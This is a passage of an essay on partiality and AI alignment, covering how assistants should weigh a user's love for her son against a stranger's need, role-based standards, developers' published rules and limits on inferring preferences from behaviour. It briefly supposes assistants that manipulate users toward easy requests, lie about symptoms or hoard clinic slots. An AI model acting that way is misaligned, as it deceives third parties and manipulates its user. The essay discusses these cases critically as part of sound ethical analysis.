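Suppose Ben's father left when Ben was a baby and now has a caring factor of 0.01 for him. A stranger who became obsessed with Ben after reading about his illness online has a caring factor of 0.5. A machine that added up everyone's utilities would give the stranger's concern fifty times as much weight as the father's. Most people would say that the father ought to care more, and that the stranger's feelings give him no say in Ben's treatment. A caring factor doesn't capture either judgement, because it measures only how much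 someone cares.

Philosophers call what people owe to those with whom they have special ties "associative duties". Lange describes several ways in which these duties seem stronger than duties to strangers. A mother may have to risk her life to pull her own child from a river, but not a stranger's. If she can help only one of two people, her duty to her child can come first even when the other person's need is more urgent. She may sometimes even be allowed to harm someone to get her child something he badly needs, when doing the same for a stranger would be wrong.

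Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against justifying such partiality by a general principle. A man can save only one of two people, and one of them is his wife. Suppose he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits a man to save his wife in situations of this kind. Williams wrote that she might have hoped the first reason would be enough for him, and that the second is "one thought too many". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams believed that the real justification for the rescue is her place in the man's life, and that impartial standards have nothing to do with it.

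In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams made a related objection about integrity. George, a chemist with a young family and no job, strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a post. If he refuses, the post will go to a chemist who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams objected that utilitarians treat George's opposition as one preference among everybody's, which George should set aside as soon as the others outweigh it, even though he has built his life around it. If George had to give up his deepest commitments whenever they were outweighed, he would no longer be acting on convictions of his own. Williams didn't claim that utilitarians always reach the wrong answer in such cases.

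Neither argument applies directly to a machine. The clinic's scheduler has no wife or convictions, and Russell's robots have no interests of their own. Ana's assistant even needs the thought that Williams found excessive. It isn't Ben's mother, so it helps him only because Ana asked, and it should also consider whether it may do what she asked. Lange points out that a permission to favour a friend belongs to the person who has the friend and does not necessarily extend to anyone else. An assistant acting for Ana can probably act on some of her permissions, such as the permission to ask for the open appointment, but few people would let it act on a mother's permission to hurt somebody.

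Williams's objection does apply to what machines might ask of people. If a household assistant rearranged Ana's week so that she spent her evenings wherever they did the most good, it would be asking her to treat her time with Ben the way the utilitarian asks George to treat his opposition to weapons.

### Projects, relationships and people

If a tie is a reason, we can ask what that reason is. According to the Bioethics Today blog post *Is partiality justified?*, the philosopher Simon Keller separates the main accounts with an example. Your parents are in one burning house, two strangers are in another, and you have time to reach only one house. If someone asks why you chose your parents, you might say "because they are *my* parents", "because they are my *parents*", or "because they are Mike and Jean".

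Williams would stress the word "my". He thought that a person's deepest projects, including the people she builds her life around, give her life its meaning and so give her reasons that others lack. This explains permissions better than duties, because someone who gives up the drums does nothing wrong, but a mother who gives up her son usually does. Lange describes two replies. A defender of Williams's view can say that bringing up a child is a joint project, and that people owe something to their partners in joint projects. Or the defender can use projects to explain only permissions, and say that Ana has duties to Ben because she has made him depend on her.

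Niko Kolodny argued in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that the reason for loving someone is your relationship with her, and that loving her partly consists in seeing that relationship as a reason to care about her. This explains what is wrong with Ben's father, who has such a relationship and doesn't respond to it, and with the stranger, who has none. A critic may object that people who rush into a burning house are thinking of their parents, not of a relationship. Kolodny answers that a person can value a relationship by attending to the other person in it.

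In *Partiality* (2013), Keller argued that Ana's reason to favour Ben comes from Ben himself. Ben matters as every child does, and his relationship with Ana is a background condition that makes his importance a reason for her in particular. But Cora matters just as much. If her importance gives Ana no reason to do anything, then Cora has no claim on Ana for Ben's to outweigh, which is harsher than what most people believe about strangers.

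In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) keeps the weight but bases it on facts about the tie instead of feelings. He proposes that an agent should add up everyone's well-being, multiplying each person's by their connectedness to the agent, a number between 0 and 1. He developed the formula for AI systems, which developers can copy and merge, and then applied it to people. Connectedness is roughly the share of the agent's identity, such as her memories and traits, that the other person carries, and people who carry the same piece split the credit for it. If a fifth of the information that makes up Ana's identity exists only in her and Ben, Ben gets credit for half of that fifth, so his connectedness to her is 0.1. The obsessed stranger would score close to 0, which seems right. But Hendrycks leaves open whether only psychological information counts. If it does, the father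 who left early might also score close to 0, and he would then have almost no reason to make up for leaving.

These accounts differ on what an assistant should do when Ana's feelings change. Suppose that after a quarrel she tells it to stop reminding her about Ben's medicine. A machine that learned only her preferences would lower her caring factor for him and stop. On Kolodny's or Keller's account, she has as much reason to look after Ben as she had before the quarrel, so a good assistant might ask whether she means it. If her reason lies in her projects, the answer depends on whether she has really given up a commitment or is only briefly angry. None of these accounts gives the assistant authority to overrule her.

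### Replies from impartial morality

Many philosophers accept that parents should favour their children but think impartial morality can explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) calls them impartialists. Their opponents, the partialists, hold that some partiality is admirable and that no impartial principle underlies it.

Peter Railton gave an impartialist explanation of why people may favour those they love in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. When Linda is unhappy, Juan pays for an extra trip to see her, although the money would do more good at a famine charity. Railton argues that a consequentialist, who judges how to live by the results, needn't calculate them for each decision. People may do more good over their lives if they love each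 other without constantly checking the results. Juan can be a good consequentialist as long as he would change his ways if he learned that they did more harm than good overall.

Lange notes that this approach explains permissions away. Juan ought to visit Linda if the visit belongs to the best life he could lead and ought to stay at home otherwise, so he is never free to do either. Keller adds that it would be depressing if people who act out of love were systematically mistaken about their own reasons.

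Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that special duties are general duties that people have divided among themselves. If everyone on a beach dives in to save a drowning swimmer, they get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, things go best if particular adults look after particular children. But this makes Ana sound too replaceable. She would have a serious complaint if the state gave Ben to a more capable neighbour, whereas a lifeguard has no complaint if the beach hires a better swimmer.

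Goodin's account does better with Cora. If special duties only share out a duty that everyone has, then the duty to a particular person returns to everyone when nobody has taken her on. Goodin applied this to refugees, whose own states have failed them. It applies equally to a patient who has no one to ring the clinic for her. Defenders of loyal assistants say that looking after Cora is somebody else's job, but on Goodin's account this is a good answer only if somebody has that job.

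Railton's explanation is harder to transfer to machines. Juan can't constantly calculate which act would do the most good, and trying would damage his marriage. A capable machine might be able to do this, and it has no marriage to damage. If designers gave it rules for its role only because following them usually does the most good, it would be ready to break them whenever it estimated that breaking them would do more good, and its estimate might be wrong.

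### Choices that no number settles

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford (not Howard Chang, who wrote about external preferences), has studied choices that nothing the chooser cares about seems to settle. Suppose Ana can spend Saturday watching Ben play in a cup final or sitting with an old friend who has just had bad news. She can't rank the two, and even when the football club offers her a free lunch, she is just as torn. Her preferences break the completeness rule, so giving each option a single number can't describe them.

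In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. This opposes the view that they are incomparable and that reason can't guide a choice between them. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and making Mozart very slightly more creative wouldn't change that. Mozart is plainly more creative than a talentless artist, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a series of artists from the talentless one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. It would be strange if one of these tiny improvements made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

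John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), explains hard choices differently. He thinks "better than" is a vague term, like "bald", with no sharp point where it starts to apply. A third explanation is that one option is better and Ana can't tell which. In that case a machine that knew her well could tell her, but if the options are on a par, there is no better option for it to find. Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one side, and so become, for instance, a mother who never misses a match. A machine that booked the match because its estimate came out 0.01 higher would have made that commitment for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant would help Ana make an informed choice and take no view on which option is best.

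Other people might be able to exploit a machine whose preferences have such gaps. Suppose Ana's assistant holds a ticket for the match with lunch. It may swap that for the visit, and then the visit for the match without lunch, because neither option is better in either swap. It would then have something plainly worse than it started with. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have shown how to avoid this while keeping the gaps. Roughly, the assistant must never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse the last swap.

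### From preferences to roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring many of these doubts together in their case against the preferentist approach, which they divide into four theses. Two are the familiar goals that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving several should satisfy their combined preferences. The other two are assumptions behind these goals. One is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. The other is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.

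They answer the claim about behaviour by arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Ana wants Ben to have the appointment because he is her son and he is ill. A machine that learned only that preference couldn't predict what she would want if her niece had the fever instead of Ben. The standard of maximising expected utility has trouble with options like Ana's two Saturdays, and it also gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable.

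Serving one person's preferences is difficult partly because they change. If a machine shapes what Ana wants, the fact that she now wants it can't justify the machine's influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that earns a reward for each request it satisfies and optimises its total reward over time. It would have an incentive to steer Ana towards requests that are easy to satisfy. For example, she might end up asking for recipes more often than for help with Ben's school.

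Combining everyone's preferences raises political problems as well as the problems of scale in Harsanyi's approach. No developer has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity equally, and anyone who did build one would hold enormous power. The calculation would also be intractable, as it was for the planners of centrally run economies.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with the standards that suit its role. They think developers largely do this already. When a company asks people to compare two answers from a chatbot, it usually asks which one follows the instructions better or is less harmful. The raters' choices are evidence of a standard for good answers, not of what the raters want for their own lives, and the company trains the model to meet that standard.

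The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is unsure about its user's preferences and doesn't assume that she wants the same things at work and at home. It recognises hard choices, and it lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to talk her out of it, and it might refuse to do the harm itself.

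In our example, the clinic's system and Ana's assistant would follow different standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She should be impartial between the candidates, judging them on merit, and impartial between her children, caring for all of them without ranking them. She may care more for her own children than for other people's. So asking whether she is impartial makes sense only if we say towards whom and in what respect. Likewise, the clinic's system must treat Ben and Cora alike, while Ana's assistant may argue for Ben within the clinic's rules. The philosopher Brad Hooker adds that people can apply a partial rule impartially, so if assistants may take their owners' side, Cora's assistant may take hers.

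Such rules limit what an assistant may do, but they don't assign a weight to Cora's interests. Suppose Ana's assistant has four ways to try to get the appointment, which is worth 5 to her.

| What the assistant could do | Chance of success | Expected gain for Ana | Within its role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the online form | 20% | 1 | Yes |
| Ring when the clinic opens and describe Ben's symptoms accurately | 50% | 2.5 | Yes |
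| Say that his temperature is higher than it is | 80% | 4 | No |
| Hold places at six clinics and cancel five | 90% | 4.5 | No |

A loyal AI would hold places at six clinics. An assistant that followed the rules would ring when the clinic opened, since that is best for Ana among the options the rules allow. If Ana loved Ben ten times as much, every expected gain would be ten times larger, but the assistant would still do the same. By contrast, the compromise objective, which added λ times the owner's utility to everyone's, can favour any of these methods if λ is large enough.

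### The rules developers have published

Researchers at DeepMind and other institutions developed a general version of this idea in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). On their account, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of four parties (itself, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense. That includes favouring its user over society, as Russell's loyal Robbie does when he steals for Harriet, and favouring society over its user, as the impartial Robbie does when he leaves her without dinner. It is hard to say what counts as undue, and the researchers look for an answer in principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

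Developers have to be more specific. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal. These are Anthropic, the operators (companies that build products on Claude) and the users, and Claude should usually trust them in that order. It should still care about the well-being of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. If Ana's assistant ran on Claude, it could therefore press for Ben without making Cora's case, but it could not lie about his temperature, because Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with.

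OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from websites, tools and other AI agents has no authority by default. If the clinic's agent told Ana's assistant to withdraw its request, the assistant would treat the message as information, not as an order. OpenAI frames its rule against misleading people mainly around the user. People outside the conversation are protected mostly by other rules, such as those against serious harm, assistance with crime and invasions of privacy. A fairness rule also requires consistent standards in similar cases, which would suit the clinic's scheduler.

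The two texts would probably lead to the same phone call in most cases, but Anthropic's version is harder to reconcile with the idea of an advocate because it counts selective emphasis as a possible form of deception. A human advocate for Ben would describe his cough at length and might not mention that he ate a good breakfast. The constitution also lets Claude withhold information, and it doesn't treat persuasive writing as lying when everyone understands that it is persuasive. But a receptionist who hears a calm account of a child's symptoms may not realise that she is listening to an advocate. The assistant could reduce the problem by saying at the start that it is calling on behalf of Ben's mother.

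A developer also needs rules for when the clinic is the operator and Ana is the user, as when she talks to a booking assistant on the clinic's website. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. The booking assistant could refuse to argue for Ben, but it could not deceive Ana in ways that harmed her, and it would have to tell her what it couldn't help with so that she could look elsewhere. If Ben's life were in danger, it would have to direct her to the emergency services even if the clinic had told it not to.

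### A floor that nobody negotiates

Some critics of preferences don't want people to negotiate the basic rules. In the workshop paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a fixed floor. An AI system should try to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Culture and preference can shape everything above the floor.

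They object to negotiated standards because the parties may hold bad values, which the procedure would then endorse. Much of their evidence concerns partiality. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was extremely widespread or quite common. In a 2019 Transparency International survey, 54 per cent of people in Lebanon had used connections to get public services. Among Europeans, 68 per cent agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain services. An assistant that adapted to local custom might suggest that Ana ring her cousin at the clinic.

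Most of these figures measure what people see or do, not what they want. A man who says that connections are the easiest way to see a doctor may hate that they are. Kazeev and Phan partly accept this when they call such behaviour a rational adaptation to bad institutions. Their evidence about approval is weaker, though fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A machine that learned from behaviour alone would still have trouble telling resignation from approval, so the figures are a reason not to copy what people do.

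Kazeev and Phan defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias by arguing that each part has an external test. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against results, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true. The test of lawfulness is whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. But a rule can pass that test and still be unfair. If the clinic put up a notice saying that it sees its staff's children first, and applied it without exception, the floor would not protect Cora. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also leave wide room for legitimate disagreement above the floor, on questions such as how far people should rely on their families in old age. Whether Ana's love should help Ben seems to be another such question, and on these Kazeev and Phan expect AI systems to adapt to the people they serve.

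### Who writes the rules, and for which role

Developers currently write the rules, and their customers are people like Ana. Cora pays developers nothing for the restraint that Ana's assistant shows. A company that let its assistant hold places at six clinics might win customers from one that didn't, so competition could weaken the protection of third parties unless clinics or governments acted to prevent it.

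Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its rules. In one small attempt in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Members of the public are well placed to negotiate such rules, because each may be in Ana's position one week and Cora's the next. But majorities can be insensitive to harms they don't suffer, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight, or even a veto, to the people a rule could hurt most. In their example, authors could stop a chatbot from reproducing copyrighted stories, even though most users would enjoy them.

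If people can't agree, the builders could use the rules that people would agree to if they bargained, which is also easier than negotiating everything. When a system hardly affects outsiders, its owner can run it as she likes. But in most of the cases that matter here, systems do affect outsiders and the parties disagree. For these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least settle on minimal safety standards, and argue that it is easier to agree on a few rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for a rule against lying about a temperature, but less so for a rule about how hard an assistant may press a tired receptionist.

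Roles can also conflict within one person. Suppose Ana works part-time at the clinic and helps to run the waiting list, and the same assistant manages her work calendar and her family's. If she asks where Ben is on the list, the assistant has to decide whether she is asking as a nurse or as a mother. The rankings in the developers' texts don't settle this, because they rank instructions by who gives them, and here Ana gives them all. Human institutions handle such conflicts by separating the roles, so the professor leaves the room when her son applies for the job. An assistant could do the same by keeping what it learns at the clinic out of Ana's family affairs, although it is useful partly because it knows about both.

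### Whether agreement brings preferences back

People decide what to agree to partly based on their preferences, so if a rule rests on agreement, Ana's love for Ben may still influence it. How much depends on what counts as a fair agreement.

Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone. If she could be Ana, Ben or Cora, her expected value would be (5 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 5 if the clinic treats Ben and 13 / 3 ≈ 4.3 if it treats Cora. She would choose to treat Ben, which is also the option with the higher simple sum.

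Other theorists think of a fair agreement as a bargain that benefits everyone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora can agree on a lottery that gives Ben the appointment with probability p and Cora otherwise, and that nobody gets it if they fail to agree. Ana then expects to gain 5p, Ben 10p and Cora 13(1 − p). Nash's solution maximises the product of these gains, 650p²(1 − p), so p is two-thirds. If Ben and Cora bargained without Ana, each would have an even chance. Ana's presence raises Ben's chance to two-thirds whatever the size of her caring factor, even 0.01, because she counts as another party who wants him to win.

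Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, and different people's objections aren't added together. Scanlon compares reasons rather than points, but if we simplify by using points, Cora's objection to losing 13 is stronger than Ben's to losing 10 or Ana's to losing 5, so the clinic treats Cora. Being unusually devoted wouldn't strengthen Ana's objection, because Scanlon asks what reasons people in a given position generally have.

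| What makes an agreement fair | Who gets the appointment |
|---|---|
| Everyone imagines an equal chance of being each person | Ben |
| Ana, Ben and Cora bargain over a lottery | Ben, with a chance of two-thirds |
| Only the two patients bargain over a lottery | Ben or Cora, with even chances |
| Nobody has a stronger objection than the person who loses | Cora |

Under Scanlon's approach, Cora would still have the strongest single objection if the clinic had to choose between treating her and treating a hundred patients who would each gain 12. Scanlon defends this kind of result when the gains to the many are trivial. In his example, a television station should interrupt a World Cup match to rescue an injured technician, however many people are watching. The result is much harder to accept when each of the many would gain almost as much as Cora.

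Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't choose between these conceptions, though they lean towards Scanlon's idea that a system's standards need a justification that nobody can reasonably reject. On that approach, preferences are evidence of what matters to people rather than something to maximise. The clinic's system could then do without any measure of Ana's love for Ben, but her own assistant would still have to know whom she cares about in order to argue for them.

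## Can a machine learn from behaviour whom a person cares about?

Schedulers, like Ana's assistant, need information about how much she cares about Ben. One that adds up everyone's utilities needs her caring factor as a number, and one that leaves out preferences about other people has to identify those preferences before it can exclude them.

Russell's third principle is that machines should learn people's preferences from their behaviour. This is easiest when a person wants something simple for herself and acts sensibly to get it. Ana's love for Ben is harder to learn, because she also acts out of habit, duty and tiredness, and because some things are good for both of them.

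### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the assistance game its formal definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The definition has these parts.

| Part of the game | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Whether Ben is ill, and whether the appointment is free |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the person and to the machine | Ana can ring the clinic or go to work; the assistant can ring, wait or ask her something |
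| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The chance that ringing the clinic gets the appointment |
| θ | A hidden parameter that only the person knows | Ana's caring factors |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | Ana's utility |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of each state and each θ, including the machine's prior | The assistant's first guesses about whom she cares for |
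| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How far ahead the assistant should plan |

Both players try to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the first reward, R₁ the next, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is a best pair of strategies in which the machine uses only the present state and its present probabilities for θ, so it doesn't have to remember everything Ana has done.

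In their main example, a person makes two items, which may be paperclips, staples or one of each. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In Russell's version θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| What the person makes | Worth to her | What the machine then makes | Worth to her | Total |
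|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples, but the machine would take this as a sign that she much prefers staples. Making one of each shows the machine that she is nearly indifferent, which leaves her 4.08 better off overall despite an immediate loss of 0.02.

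The machine has to take into account that she is anticipating its response. If she were working alone, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. With the machine's response included, making one of each leads to a total value of 51, compared with 92 × θ for making only paperclips and 92 × (1 − θ) for making only staples. She therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

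Suppose, in Ana's case, that the paperclips are hours of help for Ben and the staples are hours of help for herself. Her caring factor for him, θ / (1 − θ), is 0.5, so θ is one-third. If the ninetieth hour of help is worth as much as the first, she does best by spending both her hours on herself, after which the machine gives her 90 more. But anyone with a caring factor below about 0.8 would make the same choice, including Ben's father, whose caring factor is 0.01. The machine learns only that θ is between 0 and 41/92, so it acts on the middle of that range, 0.22. If it next has to choose between 10 hours for Ana and 30 for Ben, it will choose Ana, because 10 × 0.78 is more than 30 × 0.22, although she would have wanted Ben to get the 30 hours.

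More choices, with different amounts at stake for each person, would narrow the range. But every step of this reasoning depends on the machine knowing how Ana's desires lead to her actions.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a person by a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. A machine that watches her sees only the actions, and the paper shows that it cannot infer what she wants from them without assumptions about her planner.

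Suppose Ana gets up every time Ben cries in the night.

| What Ana wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Ben to be comforted | She does whatever best achieves her aims |
| Ben to be miserable | She always does whatever is worst for her aims |
| Nothing at all | She gets up regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly the things she does | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

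All four rows fit Ana's behaviour perfectly. Any set of wants can be paired with a planner that produces exactly what she does, because the planner could ignore the wants. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict what she would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either, since her answers are also behaviour. If she wanted Ben to be miserable but always acted against her own aims, she would say that she loved him.

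When explanations fit equally well, people usually follow Occam's razor and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. We can turn the first row into the second by putting a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner, so the two programs are almost the same length. The last two rows are close to the shortest possible explanations, because they contain little more than a description of what Ana does.

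A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to include each way in which a person falls short of her aims, and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, however, and support this with informal arguments. Their other results also require a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could always invent a language in which the right answer is a single character.

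This is less alarming in practice than in theory, since nobody seriously believes that Ana is trying to make Ben miserable and failing every night. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they did not learn by observation. Designers have to build some of these into a machine, such as the rule of noisy choice that reward models rely on.

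These assumptions become a problem when sensible people disagree about them, as they might about partiality. Suppose Ana has 100 pounds to spare and spends it on Ben's school trip instead of famine relief. She may care more about Ben than about other children. Or she may care about all children equally but notice Ben's needs more because she has breakfast with him. If the second explanation is right, her partiality is a bias like the one about the chocolate, and belongs in the planner. Both explanations predict the same payment, but a machine that accepted the first would look for other things Ben might enjoy, while one that accepted the second would suggest a charity.

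Some utilitarian designers might find the second explanation natural, though Ana would probably find it insulting. It may be best to assume that what she says about herself is true when she is calm and well informed. But designers would still have to choose that assumption, and it wouldn't settle cases where she doesn't know the answer herself.

Preferences are even harder to tell from mistakes when people's choices change over time. On Sunday, Ana plans to read to Ben on Friday evening, but on Friday she stays late at work. Economists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to mind a delay much more when it is close than when it is far off. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), showed that the behaviour of such people generally contains too little information to identify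 the best course of action for them. A machine might therefore be unable to tell whether to help Ana keep to her plan or finish her work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that machines may make systematic errors if they rely on researchers' simple models of how preferences lead to actions. A complete model would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology.

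### Envy, duty and the pleasure of helping

Even if Ana always acted sensibly, her choices might not show how much she cares about someone. Suppose she loves her sister, Eva, but also envies her a little. Her caring factor for Eva is c, and her envy, e, multiplies the gap between Eva's well-being and her own:

U(Ana) = W(Ana) + c × W(Eva) − e × (W(Eva) − W(Ana))

Collecting the terms gives

U(Ana) = (1 + e) × W(Ana) + (c − e) × W(Eva)

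If c is 0.5 and e is 0.25, her utility is 1.25 × W(Ana) + 0.25 × W(Eva). If c is 0.2 and she feels no envy, it is W(Ana) + 0.2 × W(Eva). The first is 1.25 times the second, so a very fond, envious sister would make the same choices in every situation as a mildly fond sister who feels no envy.

Ana's own assistant doesn't need to know whether she is envious, because it only has to choose as she would. But Russell wants machines to ignore envy. Suppose a machine can give 10 points of well-being to Ana or 30 to Eva. Ana's behaviour implies a caring factor of 0.2 towards Eva, so going by that, the machine should choose Ana, since 0.2 × 30 is only 6. If Ana is envious and her caring factor would be 0.5 without the envy, it should choose Eva, since 0.5 × 30 is 15. If she was never envious, it should still choose Ana. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so a machine can't carry out Russell's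 proposal without information that her choices don't contain.

Envy also causes a problem for a scheduler that adds up utilities. It multiplies everything in Ana's utility by 1.25, which gives her 25 per cent more influence. Armstrong and Mindermann treat changes of scale as harmless because they don't change what a person prefers. Such changes are harmless for an assistant loyal only to Ana, but not for a machine that has to compare her utility with Cora's.

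The calculation assumes that Ana enjoys being ahead of Eva as much as she minds being behind. If she minds being behind but doesn't enjoy being ahead, she will act as if her caring factor were 0.2 when Eva is ahead and 0.5 otherwise, and a machine could notice the change. But someone who felt no envy and cared less about people who were already doing well would behave the same way.

Feelings other than envy may also be mixed with Ana's concern for others. Suppose she leaves work early to take Ben to the doctor. She may simply want him to get well, believe that taking him is her duty, or expect to feel guilty if she doesn't. She may also enjoy being the one who helps, which the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". The best way for an assistant to help her would be different in each case.

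| Why Ana takes Ben to the doctor | If his grandmother offered to take him | How an assistant might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She wants him to get well | She would accept, if he would be as well looked after | It might leave her to do it all herself |
| She believes that it is her duty | She would probably refuse | It might arrange for the grandmother to go |
| She would feel guilty otherwise | She might accept, if somebody reassured her | It might soothe her guilt without helping Ben |
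| She enjoys being the one who helps | She would refuse | It might do the helping for her |

Her response to such an offer would rule out some of these motives. Duty and warm glow would both lead her to refuse, but if Ben got better on his own, a mother who was only doing her duty might be relieved, while one who had looked forward to helping might be a little disappointed. Few machines would observe one family in enough of these situations to tell the motives apart, and most parents have several motives at once.

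Changing who a person is with can also help. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried this in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using a model in which each agent weighs its own welfare against that of others. They report that placing agents in different groups let them reliably separate what an agent wants for itself from how altruistic it is. For example, if Ana always cooks pasta when she eats with Ben, either of them might be the one who likes it. If she cooks curry whenever he is away, Ben is probably the one who likes pasta.

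Once a machine has separated the two, its designer can choose how altruistically it behaves, and could make Ana's assistant more considerate than she is. But Ana cares a great deal about Ben, less about Eva and hardly at all about Cora, so a machine would need to see her with all three to learn how much she cares about each. A weight on other people's welfare also can't represent a duty, which might require her to take Ben to the doctor even if his grandmother would do it better.

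### What choices can reveal

*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) works out what someone's choices could in principle reveal about her altruism. In the paper, a parent makes a choice that affects both herself and her child. The paper describes her by a rule that gives her ranking of the options for each ranking her child might have, without assuming that she has a caring factor.

A parent's choices reveal her core preferences, which are the ones she follows when her child doesn't mind either way. If Ana's child Ben is equally happy with two flats and Ana picks the one near the river, she has a core preference for living near the river. If the range of preferences a child might have is rich enough, only one set of core preferences fits a parent's behaviour.

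Choices can also show that one parent is more altruistic than another. Dziewulski and Woźny define the first parent as more altruistic if the child would like her choices at least as much as the second's, whatever the child's tastes were. A parent is altruistic in absolute terms if she is more altruistic than someone with the same core preferences who ignores the child. They prove that this is true exactly when she follows her core preferences wherever her child agrees with them. She may overrule Ben when they disagree, but if she would take him to a museum against his wishes, she must also take him when he wants to go.

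The definition leaves many parents unranked. Suppose Ana would make any child learn the piano and Dan would make any child play football. Neither is more altruistic, because some children would be happier with Ana and some with Dan.

It also provides no number like 0.5, and Dziewulski and Woźny explain why such numbers are suspect. Suppose Ana would gain 1 point from a trip to the museum, Ben would rather stay at home, and she adds his utility to her own. We could say that he loses half a point from the trip or that he loses 2 points, since both represent the same preference for staying at home. With the first number she takes him to the museum, and with the second they stay at home. So even if we know that she counts his utility in full, we can't predict her choice until we fix the scale of his utility. From her choices, we can learn only her caring factor multiplied by that scale.

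These results are enough for Ana's assistant, which can learn how she would choose without learning a caring factor, but not for a scheduler that adds her utility to Cora's. They also depend on strong assumptions: the parent knows her child's preferences exactly, her choices affect the child but the child's don't affect her, and reciprocity and dislike of inequality are left out. To apply the definition in full, a machine would have to know what Ana would do if Ben had quite different tastes. It can observe her choices only for Ben as he is, although his tastes will change as he grows up.

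### Building preferences out of fragments

If a machine can't work out what people want from their behaviour, it could look at their thoughts instead. Armstrong has proposed doing this by collecting preference fragments (small, incomplete judgements) and building a utility function from them. He gave the plan at least a 10 per cent chance of working.

In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong gave an early definition of a fragment. The things a person is thinking about are the foreground, and everything else is the background. A fragment is the judgement that one foreground is better than another as long as the background stays within its normal range. If Ana is deciding whether to walk or run home to Ben, the national income of Sweden is in the background and would matter only if something extraordinary had happened to it. Armstrong found problems with this definition and replaced it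 with a more general kind of ranking that may leave some options uncompared.

The plan has several steps:

1. Ask the person short hypothetical questions, and record the judgements that they call to mind. Long or strange questions might create preferences that she didn't have before.
2. Give each fragment a weight for how strongly she feels it, with less weight for unfamiliar situations.
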